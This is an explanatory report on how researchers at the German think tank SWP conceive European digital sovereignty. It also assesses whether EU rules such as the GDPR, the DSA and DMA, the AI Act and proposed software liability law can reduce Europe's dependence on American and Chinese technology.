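# The German think tank SWP on European digital sovereignty and EU regulation of AI

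## What is SWP, and what do its researchers mean by digital sovereignty?

The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) is a research institute in Berlin that advises the German government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on foreign and security policy. Several of its researchers work on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the European Union to set and enforce its own rules for digital technology and to keep acting when suppliers or other states apply pressure. A related term, technological sovereignty, means secure access to and control over key technologies such as chips, cloud services and AI. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

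Digital sovereignty is a foreign policy issue because Europe buys so much of its technology abroad. Paulus and Voelsen write in *What If Washington Weaponises Europe's Dependence on US Technology* (2026) that US companies lead in cloud services, data centres, mobile operating systems, social media and AI. China's Huawei is one of the leading suppliers in mobile networks.

### An institute close to the state

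SWP is a foundation under the German Civil Code. According to SWP's *Legal Status*, its statutes commit it to research on international politics "in consultation with the German Bundestag and the German government", and to independent advice based on that research. Its endowment is only €53,000, so it depends on funding from others, most of it public. The Bundestag approves a yearly grant within the budget of the Federal Chancellery. In 2023 the grant came to €17.7 million, and SWP raised another €4.6 million for particular projects. SWP's *Sponsors and Funding Institutions* lists the Federal Foreign Office, the Robert Bosch Foundation and the German Research Foundation among its outside funders over the years.

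The chancellor's office funds SWP, but the institute accepts no research commissions and chooses its own topics. Its supervisory body, the Council, has three groups of members: one representative of each party in the Bundestag, senior people from the ministries, and figures from public life and universities. No group has a majority, and elections require two thirds of the votes. These rules make it hard for one party or ministry to steer the research. SWP still works closely with policymakers. Staff of the parliamentary groups and ministries discuss its research plan every three years, and its papers tend to end with advice for the German government or the EU. Researchers also meet officials in confidence, so much of their advice is never published.

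SWP publishes in three main formats. The SWP-Aktuell is a short paper in German, usually of eight pages or fewer, and the SWP Comment is its English equivalent. The Research Paper (in German, SWP-Studie) runs from about thirty pages to more than a hundred and sometimes collects chapters by many authors. Only the Director of Research reviews an SWP-Aktuell or a Comment. A fact-checker then compares its statements with the sources, which the authors must provide but do not list in footnotes. A colleague, normally from another division, reviews a Research Paper first, and then the Director or another member of the executive board does. All of these reviews are internal, so even a Research Paper has not had the outside review that an academic journal would arrange.

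SWP takes no political stance as an institute, and its researchers, who number about 70, "may hold different and even opposing views", according to SWP's *How We Work*. Even after review, a paper does not represent the institute's position, and each one carries a note that it reflects its authors' views. SWP's researchers do hold different views on digital sovereignty.

Annegret Bendiek, a political scientist, has worked at SWP since 2005 and writes mainly on EU foreign policy and cybersecurity. Her 2022 byline lists her as deputy head of the EU/Europe research division, a post she left in 2023, according to SWP's *PD Dr. habil. Annegret Bendiek*; the institute's podcast introduces her as a senior fellow. Daniel Voelsen came to SWP in 2017 and has headed the Global Issues research division since 2021, according to SWP's *Dr. Daniel Voelsen*. Alexandra Paulus joined in 2024 from the think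 tank interface and is a senior associate in the International Security division. According to SWP's *Dr. Alexandra Paulus*, she also co-heads a cross-divisional research cluster on cybersecurity and digital policy. The three approach the same problem from European integration, global order and military security respectively, which probably explains some of their differences.

### Sovereignty through common rules

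The fullest account of the concept is *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty* (2022), a Comment by Bendiek and Isabella Stürzer, then a student assistant at SWP. Bendiek and Stürzer trace the vocabulary to industry. Business representatives warned that European countries depended on technologies whose availability, integrity and controllability they could not guarantee, and that Europe lacked factories and research spending of its own. Their concern was technological sovereignty. The broader phrase "digital sovereignty" came into use alongside it because much of the debate was about vulnerable infrastructure, which people also discussed as a matter of cybersecurity.

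Bendiek and Stürzer describe sovereignty as "a process, not a status quo". The EU exercises it by forming positions in open debate at home and then taking them to international bodies such as the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the forum that the EU and the United States set up in 2021. Unlike a legal status, which a state either has or lacks, sovereignty in this sense can grow or shrink, and it involves the member states, the EU and international bodies together.

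The practice has two sides. Internally, the EU agrees common rules on questions that no member state can settle alone, such as who is liable for what happens on an online platform, and each agreement ties the members closer together. Externally, it requires foreign companies to follow those rules if they want to sell in its market, and the companies then apply them abroad, a mechanism known as the Brussels effect. Bendiek and Stürzer call both processes "re-sovereignisation", the recovery of control that the digital economy had eroded.

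They illustrate how the two sides connect with the transfer of personal data to the United States. In 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down the privacy shield, the agreement that had allowed such transfers. To replace it, the Europeans would first have to agree among themselves on what they could accept, which is the internal side. Otherwise the EU would have no credible mandate to negotiate. A new agreement would then show foreign companies and governments that EU data protection would last, which is the external side.

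A diagram near the start of the Comment sorts EU measures under four headings.

| Heading in the diagram | Measures | What they deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Internal market standards | E-commerce directive; Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act; gatekeeper regulation | Online services and the power of the largest platforms |
| Digital sovereignty | NIS Directive; NIS 2.0 Directive; Cybersecurity Act | Security of networks and certification of IT products |
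| Technological sovereignty | AI Act; Chips Act; semiconductor research strategy | Risks of AI; chip research and production |
| Data sovereignty | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); Data Act; Third Country Transfer Module | Personal data, commercial use of data, transfers outside the EU |

Below the headings, the diagram runs from the harmonisation of rules inside the EU, through the Brussels effect, to foreign companies such as Microsoft and Meta and to the American debate on a federal privacy law.

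The diagram's sorting is untidy. "Digital sovereignty" is both the title of the whole diagram and the name of one heading, where it means little more than cybersecurity. Under technological sovereignty, the Chips Act and the research strategy are meant to give Europe more capacity of its own. The AI Act instead sets duties for companies according to the risk their systems pose, and Europe could fully enforce it while importing every AI model it used. The diagram also mixes laws with plans. In March 2022 the Chips Act and the AI Act were still proposals (they were adopted in 2023 and 2024 respectively), and nobody had yet worked out a transfer module that would satisfy the court.

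Bendiek and Stürzer write that Europe cannot achieve digital sovereignty alone, because it lacks production capacity, big technology companies and some of the infrastructure, and that its public administrations rely on American products. But they see this dependence as mutual, because American companies need European customers. Meta, for example, which earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, hinted in 2020 that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram but quickly backed down. They conclude that the EU should keep exporting its rules while cooperating with Washington.

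Four years later Bendiek put more weight on supply. *Digital and Cyber Policy* (Bendiek and Tobias Scholz 2026), a Research Paper chapter that compares the EU with India, keeps the internal and external sides but describes the EU's approach as "strategic dependency management". Bendiek and Scholz see the EU as seeking several sources for essential goods so that the failure of one does not endanger its market. They now treat access to chips, software and expertise as a source of power in its own right. In their account, the EU's approach is still based on the single market and its rule that companies receive equal treatment wherever they come from.

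### Sovereignty through the capacity to hold out

Voelsen (2025), in *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* ("Technology policy under Trump II"), starts from a different danger, that the US government might use reliance on American companies against Europe. His SWP-Aktuell does not formally define digital sovereignty, but it offers a usable test in its argument that Germany should make its essential digital infrastructure sovereign enough that the US government cannot use it as a means of pressure. The infrastructure he lists covers public administration, networks, digital identities and the online spaces where democratic debate takes place.

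According to Voelsen, Germany could rebuild technological independence over decades through research funding, public contracts and private initiative. In the short to medium term, it would have to secure the essential infrastructure, at national level if Europe cannot agree. He expects this second task alone to be as major a change as Germany's exit from nuclear power or its turn away from Russian gas, with substantial extra costs and domestic resistance.

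Voelsen wants Germany to expand its own capabilities and diversify its supply of hardware and software, but he writes that national autarky cannot sensibly be the goal. There are good practical reasons for this. *Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an overview from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, notes that Europe has no significant deposits of the rare earths used in important components, so it will import them whatever its policy. Dependence on American cloud services has no such natural cause. It developed over the years, and a choice between several suppliers may be enough to reduce it.

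Voelsen still considers a state's right to regulate companies part of its sovereignty, and he wants the EU to defend its digital laws against American pressure. But he argues that rules are worth having only if the state can enforce them without putting itself at risk. A government that fears losing its software updates will hesitate to fine the company that supplies them.

Voelsen's concern is also closer to what sovereignty has traditionally meant between states. The Weizenbaum Institute refers to the United Nations Charter, in which internal sovereignty is a state's freedom to choose its own political and economic system and external sovereignty is its protection against force from outside. Bendiek and Stürzer also distinguish internal from external sovereignty, but by external sovereignty they mean influence over others. Voelsen brings back the idea of protection from others, in the milder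 form of protection from economic and technical coercion. EU policy seems to be moving the same way. In *Having Your Digital Cake and Eating It*, Lucenti (2026) contrasts an EU narrative of openness and "digital connectivity" with a more recent, defensive narrative of digital sovereignty, which stresses European industry, diversified supply chains and less reliance on outside powers.

### A ministry in an American cloud

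Suppose a German ministry keeps its email, files and office software on a US company's cloud service. The company complies with the GDPR, has every security certificate that EU law requires, and follows the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, a set of data protection commitments that Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft have implemented.

This is a success by the standard of Bendiek and Stürzer's 2022 Comment. The ministry has the same legal protection as one in Lisbon or Warsaw, and a powerful foreign company has changed its conduct to stay in the European market. Equal treatment even counts against preferring a European supplier, since the American one has met every condition.

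In a dispute over trade or security, the US government might press the company to suspend the service. Paulus and Voelsen describe such a case, in which several German authorities suddenly lose access to their cloud-based office software. A milder measure would be to stop security updates, which Voelsen says would put public administration in much of Europe at risk. The ministry's software would keep running, but attackers could exploit its known flaws. European law might entitle the ministry to damages or allow a regulator to impose a fine, but neither would restore access to the files quickly. By Voelsen's test, the ministry lacked digital sovereignty even before the suspension, no matter how good its contract was.

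Bendiek and Stürzer's argument suggests that the company would refuse because it needs the European market. That is a fair point about what the company wants, but it is weaker once a government gives the orders. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, the US Department of Commerce forced Google to stop doing business with the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, even though Huawei was a large customer. Huawei belonged to a rival power, and an order against a German ministry would be a far graver step between allies. Still, the case shows that the legal means exist, and that mutual dependence between companies and customers restrains a government only if the government cares about the companies' losses.

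The ministry could pass Voelsen's test without building its own cloud. It could keep the American service, store current copies of its files elsewhere and rehearse a move to another supplier. A second American cloud would not be enough, because the US government could reach both. A sovereign state would also want to meet the 2022 standard, because Voelsen's test does not cover whether the ministry treats citizens' data lawfully. An office with its own servers and no data protection would easily pass the test but fail that standard.

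### Is the term too vague to guide policy?

The Weizenbaum Institute calls digital sovereignty a "high-value word", one that nobody can be against. Politicians, companies and activists attach it to different, sometimes contradictory demands. It makes those demands sound worthy without committing anyone to a promise that others could check. The German SWP paper SWP-Aktuell 79 (2022) observed that German politicians readily professed their belief in digital sovereignty but lacked a coherent strategy for putting it into effect. There is still no single definition at EU level, according to *Sovereignty in European international digital policy* (Teevan, Pearson and Muscat, 2026), although policymakers increasingly agree on reducing critical dependencies and making the European economy more competitive.

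The Weizenbaum Institute wants to keep the word "sovereignty" but proposes asking who is to become sovereign, and over what. Bendiek and Stürzer give a broad answer. They want the EU to become sovereign in areas ranging from chips to hate speech, and they want its citizens and companies to have sovereignty over their data. Because they treat sovereignty as a process, they don't say when the EU would have enough of it, so almost any new digital law could count as progress. Parts of their account can still be checked, such as whether Meta changed its terms of service after an EU ruling or whether member states apply a directive in the same way. These checks show how far EU rules reach, but the ministry would have got no warning from them.

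Voelsen's answer is narrower and withstands the criticism better. He wants the state to be sovereign over a short list of infrastructures, and an official could test most of them by cutting the ministry off from its American supplier for a day and seeing what still works. But the criticism applies in part, because he does not say how long the ministry must be able to hold out or how much extra cost the protection would justify. Without such a threshold, a finance minister could accept his goal and fund almost none of it. His list also includes the digital public sphere, where this test would not work, and there is no agreed measure of when public debate on American platforms is safe from American pressure.

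## Can EU rules, including the AI Act, make Europe sovereign?

Bendiek and Stürzer see regulation as the EU's most important means of recovering control over the digital economy, and it works through the Brussels effect. Foreign companies accept EU rules because they cannot afford to lose European customers. Running one version of a digital service everywhere is often cheaper than running a different one in each country, so they extend the European version to the rest of the world. They then lobby their own governments to pass similar laws.

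Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect in 2012, identified the conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the institutions to supervise it and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as a consumer market. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets.

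Bendiek and Stuerzer (2023), in *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*, also describe what happens inside the EU. Member states have a reason to compromise because they know that a common rule will carry weight abroad. Foreign governments and companies in turn take the rule seriously because the EU will not readily reopen a bargain that 27 states took so long to reach.

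### Meta, privacy law and the Cloud Code

Bendiek and Stürzer's main example is Meta's retreat from its 2020 threat to leave Europe, the source of a quarter of its revenue. Meta executives made the threat in response to the Privacy Shield ruling and dropped it when the Europeans did not change their position.

The episode is good evidence that Meta needed the European market, but weaker evidence that EU rules controlled what Meta did with European data. Companies could still transfer data to the United States under standard contracts, and the EU adopted a successor to the privacy shield only in July 2023. It survived its first court challenge in September 2025, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) describes the system as "visibly under strain".

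The negotiations over that successor may show European influence better than Meta's retreat does, because a foreign government changed its own practice. President Biden ordered new safeguards for American signals intelligence to meet European concerns, but he did so by executive order, which a later president can revoke.

Bendiek and Stürzer also point to the joint call by Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for a US federal privacy law similar to the GDPR. Such a law would have given legal certainty to companies that already followed the European rules. The four companies may also have wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The 2022 Comment describes only a debate in Washington. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, mentions clearer cases of legal influence, namely California's consumer privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020, which were both inspired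 by the GDPR.

Bendiek and Stürzer misdescribe their third example, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct. They write that the code is not legally binding, but also that only companies that comply with it receive permission to offer cloud services in the EU. The code is voluntary. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, reviewed it before its approval and called codes of conduct "voluntary accountability tools" in its *Opinion 16/2021 on the draft decision of the Belgian Supervisory Authority* (2021). A provider that joins can choose which of its services to enter, and can use membership to help show that it meets Article 28 of the GDPR, which governs companies that process data on a customer's behalf. If the provider breaks the code, the monitoring body can expel it but cannot bar it from the market.

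JD Supra's *What You Should Know About the EU Cloud*, written after the Belgian authority approved the code in May 2021, says that only "a handful" of companies had joined by then. If the code had been a licence, Europe would have been left with hardly any cloud providers. The EDPB also cleared a second code, for providers of cloud infrastructure, at the same time. All providers have to follow the GDPR whether or not they join a code, so Google Cloud, Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud seem to have taken part because they found it useful to show customers their compliance. That is a weaker influence than the power to shut them out. The 2023 article does not repeat the claim about permission.

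### Changing how platforms do business

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) interfere more deeply in how companies make money. The DSA covers how online platforms handle hate speech and illegal content, and requires them to disclose how they store and sell user data. Under the DMA, the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, may no longer use their position to advertise their own products more prominently than those of the small firms that depend on them. They must also let users uninstall software and allow other companies' services to work with theirs.

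American officials complained that the DMA singled out US companies. They also warned that phones would become less secure if users could install apps from outside Apple's and Google's stores. Bendiek and Stuerzer regard companies' heavy lobbying as a sign that the EU had set the agenda and companies were reacting. That is plausible, but companies also lobby because they expect to weaken a rule. Microsoft, for instance, accepted the DMA but asked for further guidance, which Bendiek and Stuerzer interpret as an attempt to keep the business model of large technology companies mostly intact.

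The 2023 article is more cautious than the Comment about what regulation can achieve. Bendiek and Stuerzer write that the platform laws give the EU some leverage but do not make up for its lack of a competitive big technology company. They also find that the EU cannot shape the transatlantic chip supply chain as it would like. By their account, rules can strengthen Europe's negotiating position without making it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

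### The AI Act, from proposal to law

The 2022 Comment discusses the AI Act, then still a Commission proposal from 2021, as only one of several instruments. Bendiek and Stürzer present it as a way to control access to the market. Each AI product falls into a risk category, which determines the conditions under which a company can sell it. Companies welcomed having a framework but did not know how strictly officials would interpret the criteria. A developer might spend money developing an application and then find that it could never sell it in Europe, so some might not invest at all.

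The Trade and Technology Council was supposed to reduce this uncertainty. One of its ten working groups was to make the Act's broad wording more precise, and Bendiek and Stürzer expected companies to cooperate because they could hardly keep growing without Europe. The plan also needed a US administration willing to cooperate. The Commission's suggestion of a council attracted little attention in mid-2020, during Trump's first term, and the council first met under Biden, in Pittsburgh in September 2021. It had no power to write EU law. The European Parliament and the member states settled the Act's text, changing it substantially before adopting it in 2024.

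The biggest change came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when legislators added duties for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many purposes and often form the basis of other companies' products. According to Crum, most of the final Act deals with these models or with high-risk systems, to which 44 of its 113 articles apply.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
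| What the rules cover | AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure | Models with many possible uses, such as large language models |
| Main duties | A system for finding and reducing risks, which providers largely certify themselves | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models also testing, risk reduction and tracking of serious incidents |
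| Supervisor | National market surveillance authorities | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 2 August 2025 |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as one of the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Act also prohibits a few uses of AI and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their annual turnover for most breaches. Crum expects such fines to be rare, since companies first get a chance to respond and correct the problem.

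The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set the start dates for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Under the original timetable, the next stages were due in August 2026 and August 2027 (the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The postponement gives makers of high-risk systems at least another year to comply. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 (Kempe-Müller and Wybitul, *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung*, 2025). Of the Act's duties, these most directly affect the large American developers.

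The division of supervision also matters for sovereignty. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls it a "hybrid enforcement model". The Commission can deal with a large model developer on behalf of the whole EU, but national authorities supervise high-risk systems, and they start from different positions. Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name its authorities, which Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes to the early end of the governing coalition.

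The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators settled this exemption late in the negotiations, according to the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that European defence companies are already developing AI under the exemption. The EU's main law on AI therefore leaves out the uses closest to sovereignty in the traditional sense of protection against outside force.

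The AI Act has not been a focus of Bendiek's work. Her list of publications up to April 2023, *Publikationen*, includes a working paper on the DSA and DMA but no SWP paper devoted to the AI Act. In the SWP Comment *The global debate on the future of artificial intelligence* (2018), Dickow and Voelsen called on Germany to work for international regulation of AI in politically sensitive areas, three years before the Commission proposed the Act.

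### A global standard or one approach among several?

Bradford suggested in 2023 that AI might be the next field for the Brussels effect. Crum doubts it, partly because AI products are easier to adapt to each market than social networks. A carmaker can install different AI in the cars it sells in Europe, and many smartphone apps already differ from country to country. Users can also replace one AI model with another without losing contact with their friends or customers, so he expects the AI market to remain more fragmented than the one for online platforms.

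Crum's other reason is that the Act leaves many details to technical standards and codes of practice, which industry helps to write. A foreign parliament can copy a ban on a particular use of AI fairly easily, but a procedure whose results are still open is much harder to copy. He therefore prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which several regulators face the same uncertain problem, try different rules and borrow what seems to work elsewhere. Under this theory, the EU would learn from other countries as well as teach them.

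This is convincing for high-risk systems, which companies often build for a particular use and place, but less so for general-purpose models. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, think the development of large models concentrates AI further in a few companies, and interpret the Act as partly a reaction to the power of non-European platforms. A developer that has trained one very expensive model for the whole world is unlikely to train another just for Europe. If it tests the model and reduces its risks to satisfy the AI Office, users elsewhere will probably benefit too.

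The developer could also keep the model out of Europe, at least for a while. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) notes that technology firms increasingly withhold new services from European consumers and blame EU laws. Some of this may be a bargaining tactic, as it seems to have been with Meta in 2020. But delaying a new product costs a company much less than closing an established one, so the threat is easier to carry out. The Centre still thinks the main causes of the Brussels effect remain, including Europe's position as the world's largest importer of digital services.

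Early signs favour Crum, although he wrote in August 2025, when it was too soon to measure the Act's influence. Participants at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February issued a statement with many of the same concerns as the AI Act, but they did not name the Act as a major source. China and all the EU member states signed the statement, but the United States and Britain declined. Young (2022), in *Wrestling Referees*, had already warned that assuming the Brussels effect works across all of digital policy often overstates the EU's influence.

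Even if the AI Act's rules applied worldwide, they would not give Europe its own AI industry. Fidato and Lonardo (2025), in *The Foreign Affairs Aspects of the Artificial Intelligence Policy*, write that EU institutions hope regulation will eventually make Europe competitive in AI, but that "reality is not proving them right". Dependence on foreign suppliers can also weaken the rules. Ruschemeier and Bareis say that public authorities use Microsoft's office software heavily, even though it does not comply with the GDPR, because the authorities feel unable to do without it. In such a case the EU cannot credibly threaten to shut the supplier out, and the Brussels effect depends on that threat.

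### Liability for insecure software

Alexandra Paulus takes this dependence into account in her June 2026 Comment, *Cybersecurity Needs Secure Software*, and still recommends more regulation. She sees a market failure in which software vendors know how to avoid many common errors but have little reason to spend money on it, because their customers usually bear the cost of those errors. In July 2024, for example, the US company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of its security software to all its Windows customers at once, which crashed 8.5 million devices and caused more than $5.4 billion in damage. Standard checks would have found the error, and best practice was to release the update in stages.

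The EU already has some of the rules that Paulus wants. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting. Vendors that break the rules will face fines and may have to withdraw their products. A 2024 directive makes vendors liable for defective software without proof of intent or negligence, but only private individuals can claim, and only for personal injury or damage to property or data. If a faulty update disabled every computer in a German ministry, the ministry could not use the directive to recover its costs. Its contract might not help either, because the largest vendors can often exclude liability. Paulus proposes a European software liability law that would also cover companies, public authorities and purely financial losses.

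Paulus would introduce this law before any special regime for AI. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in October 2025. Paulus argues that AI applications are primarily software, so a general law would presumably cover many of the same cases, and legislators could then examine what was missing. The AI Act has a small place in her plan, which lists high-risk AI alongside medical devices and motor vehicles as products that already have their own safety rules.

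Paulus is less confident than Bendiek and Stürzer that foreign companies will stay. She warns that US vendors might leave if Germany or the EU passed strong rules, and that Europe has no alternative to some of their products. Much of the disagreement comes from the different products they have in mind. Meta had more to lose by leaving than Europeans did, since they could manage without Instagram for a month, but a hospital cannot manage without its operating system. The EU's bargaining power is therefore weakest with the suppliers it needs most, although they would also lose a lot of revenue by leaving.

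According to Paulus, no country outside the EU has so far followed it by giving software users a comparable right to claim under product liability law. The Biden administration discussed such a right, but the Trump administration wants less digital regulation.

Paulus thinks the costs of cyberattacks probably justify stricter rules anyway. Attacks cost German companies more than €200 billion in 2025, and many succeed only because software has known flaws. Better software would make Europe harder for Russian or Chinese hackers to attack, even if the software still came from the United States. Regulation can deliver this benefit without the Brussels effect if the authorities enforce the rules.

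German authorities may not enforce the EU's rules strictly. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) enforces the NIS 2 Directive, which sets security duties for providers of cloud software, and will also enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. Only about half of the companies that NIS 2 covers have registered, and the BSI's president has said the agency will generally not fine companies that break the rules. Paulus wants the BSI to impose fines, including on American companies, once European governments have discussed software and AI security with Washington.

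## Where do SWP authors place Europe between the United States and China?

How strictly Europe can enforce its digital rules depends partly on its relations with the United States and China, and SWP authors' views of those relations changed considerably between 2019 and 2026. They first wanted Europe to keep some distance from both powers, and then to ally itself with the United States. More recently they have treated the United States as a danger in its own right.

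### A third way between two models

In their December 2019 Comment, *Europe’s Third Way in Cyberspace*, Annegret Bendiek and her co-author Martin Schallbruch, of the Berlin business school ESMT, looked for a path between the American market economy and China's authoritarian state capitalism. The Comment dealt with the EU Cybersecurity Act, which had created a voluntary European scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Bendiek and Schallbruch hoped the scheme would spread abroad, as the GDPR had.

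The dispute over Huawei showed what a third way could mean in practice. The US government regarded the company as a Trojan horse for Beijing. The European Commission was inclined to judge the equipment rather than its country of origin, and to let Huawei help build Europe's 5G mobile networks under tight controls if all suppliers met strict certification criteria.

However, a certificate issued today is a poor guide to the same network equipment next year, because suppliers regularly update the software and operators hardly notice what has changed. Bendiek and Schallbruch concede that technology cannot remove doubts about a manufacturer, and that EU governments have to make a political judgement about whom to trust.

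They wanted to combine digital sovereignty with "strategic interdependence", the idea that countries become more secure as their economies and institutions grow together. They feared that building a European Google or WhatsApp would carry risks for innovation and security, and thought that terms such as "weaponized interdependence" helped to legitimise restrictions on digital trade. Their best example of peaceful interdependence was European integration, but it is a doubtful model for dealing with great powers because EU members settle their disputes through a common court and parliament, which they don't share with the United States or China.

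Bendiek and Schallbruch saw the United States as a partner with which Europe had conflicts over data protection and competition law. They also wrote that Europe had long ignored the dominance of American internet companies. But they treated the conflicts as ones that regulation could manage.

### An alliance for "democratic technology"

By March 2022 Bendiek had become more supportive of close ties with the United States. Bendiek and Stürzer supported an alliance on "democratic technology", which the EU and the United States would develop in the Trade and Technology Council. They argued that the two sides needed each other economically and that both were liberal democracies while autocracies were gaining ground. They also saw a shared commitment to democratic values and fair competition as setting the two apart from their Chinese competitors.

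Some of the evidence for this position is weak. Bendiek and Stürzer write that the EU and the United States have 21 per cent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity but account for 43 per cent of the consumption of digital devices, and they see in this a potentially dangerous dependence on Chinese manufacturers. But the figures do not show where the EU and the United States get the rest of their chips, and Bendiek and Stürzer report in the same Comment that a single Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the most advanced type. They also write that only the United States can currently compete with companies such as Huawei, but Huawei's main rivals in mobile networks are the Swedish company Ericsson and the Finnish company Nokia.

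The alliance they proposed had conditions. They wanted the EU to cite Huawei's case when it sought to protect its citizens' data from American intelligence agencies, as a reminder that companies that reject European standards can lose market access.

### The former partner as a danger

Three years later Voelsen called the United States, the former partner, a danger to Europe's economy and democracy. In his view, Trump is trying to reshape the US system of government along authoritarian lines, and technology companies are one of the few groups powerful enough to resist. These companies are also an important source of American power abroad.

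Voelsen believes that Trump has made a pact with US technology companies, in which their leaders show loyalty, or at least refrain from criticism, in return for deregulation at home and support against foreign regulators. Elon Musk backed Trump's 2024 campaign with money and his platform X, and then received a role in reorganising the government. After the election, Meta ended its independent fact-checking programme in the United States, and technology executives attended Trump's inauguration, for which their companies had reportedly paid $1 million. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft still faced antitrust proceedings, which Voelsen expected Trump to keep using as a threat.

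The pact is an inference from how the two sides behaved. Executives who fear an antitrust case may keep quiet without supporting the president, in which case "pact" overstates the relationship. The loyalty can also end, as Musk's public quarrel with Trump in June 2025 showed. The motive may not matter much for Europe, since a frightened company is no more likely than a loyal one to defy an order from Washington.

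Voelsen expects the United States to oppose any binding global rules for digital technology. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which set the aim of regulating important digital developments together but left many details for later. Five months later the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement even though it was not binding, which fits Voelsen's expectation. Britain had initiated a similar declaration in 2023 but did not sign this one either, which Voelsen thinks was a concession to Washington. No other state can force the United States to accept rules, so Voelsen advises Europe to assume that there will be no effective global regulation. This makes European law more important, and the Trump administration is attacking it.

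The Trump administration links its complaints about this law to trade and defence. In Davos in January 2025, Trump described European regulation of American companies as an additional tariff. The following month he ordered US agencies to investigate "unfair" treatment of these companies, explicitly naming the EU. During the election campaign, J. D. Vance had asked why the United States should protect Europeans through NATO if they regulated companies such as X. The EU therefore has to consider whether a fine against X might harm its carmakers or its security.

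There is some evidence that this kind of linkage works. In Lippert and Mair's *With, Without, Against Washington* (2026), the Research Paper that also contains Paulus and Voelsen's chapter, Sascha Lohmann and Johannes Thimm argue that the EU held back its counter-tariffs in the 2025 trade dispute out of concern that Washington might stop helping Ukraine altogether. That dispute was not mainly about technology, but the same fear could make the EU hesitate to enforce its digital laws.

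Voelsen writes that Europe could resist such pressure if its governments agreed on why digital policy matters, but in April 2025 they did not. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was considering leaving the European satellite project IRIS² and relying on Musk's Starlink. EU members were divided over "chat control", a proposal that threatened reliable end-to-end encryption, and had no clear position on X or TikTok. Beijing had long tried to undermine a common European technology policy, and Washington was now adding its own pressure.

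### What a "EuroStack" would leave out

Voelsen gives familiar examples of dependence, such as Microsoft's security updates, American cloud services and social media. In *Europe's Cybersecurity Depends on the United States* (2025), Alexandra Paulus adds five that get less attention.

| What Europe relies on | Who provides or funds it | What Europe could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Security software, such as firewalls and antivirus programs | Broadcom, Cloudflare, IBM, Microsoft | Protection while users look for new suppliers |
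| Commercial information on attackers | CrowdStrike, Google, IBM, Recorded Future | Knowledge of the most advanced attackers |
| Military information on attackers | US Cyber Command, which searches partner countries' networks at their invitation | Information on Russian activities, especially in the Baltic states and Southeast Europe |
| Databases of software flaws | The non-profit MITRE, with US government money, and a US standards agency | Fast repair of flaws; some security programs would stop working |
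| Security of open-source software | US civilian agencies and the military research agency DARPA | Money to secure components that almost all software contains |

Many Europeans who worry about American technology want a "EuroStack", meaning European hardware, operating systems and applications. Paulus argues that it would not end dependence on American technology. A European operating system would have flaws too, and its users would need a way to track them. MITRE's database, known as CVE, gives every known flaw a number so that researchers, vendors and security teams know they are discussing the same one. The EU launched its own database in May 2025, but it still builds on CVE data.

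Information on attackers is harder to replace. Companies that sell security software learn about new attacks from their customers' devices, so the companies with the most customers tend to know the most. A new European supplier would begin with few customers and would therefore know little about what attackers were doing. The dependence is partly mutual, because the American companies need data from European customers.

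The CVE database is a simpler problem, since Europe could pay for it. In April 2025 MITRE announced that US funding would end and that the database would close. The US government reversed course the next day, but extended funding for only eleven months and on a limited basis. Paulus places this episode in the context of the Trump administration's spending cuts, not of any quarrel with Europe, so US budget decisions can evidently harm Europe even when they have nothing to do with it.

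### The Digital Dependence Index

Paulus gives no market shares, so readers cannot tell from her Comment whether Europe's dependence is growing. Researchers at the University of Bonn have tried to measure this with their Digital Dependence Index, which they updated in partnership with the Vodafone Institute, the telecoms company's think tank. They scored 51 countries, 16 of them European, for each year from 2010 to 2023. The scores draw on each country's trade in information and communication technology (ICT) goods and services, and on its reliance on foreign platforms and patents. A higher score means greater dependence on foreign technology.

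Europe's digital dependence score rose by about 0.5 percentage points over thirteen years, according to the University of Bonn's *Europe's Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026), while China's fell by nearly 11 points and that of the United States by 6. European countries depend almost entirely on foreign platforms. The title slightly overstates Europe's rise, and the more important finding is that the other two powers reduced their dependence while Europe did not. Mayer and Lu (2023), in *Digital Autonomy?*, had also found a widening gap between European countries and the United States, China and South Korea.

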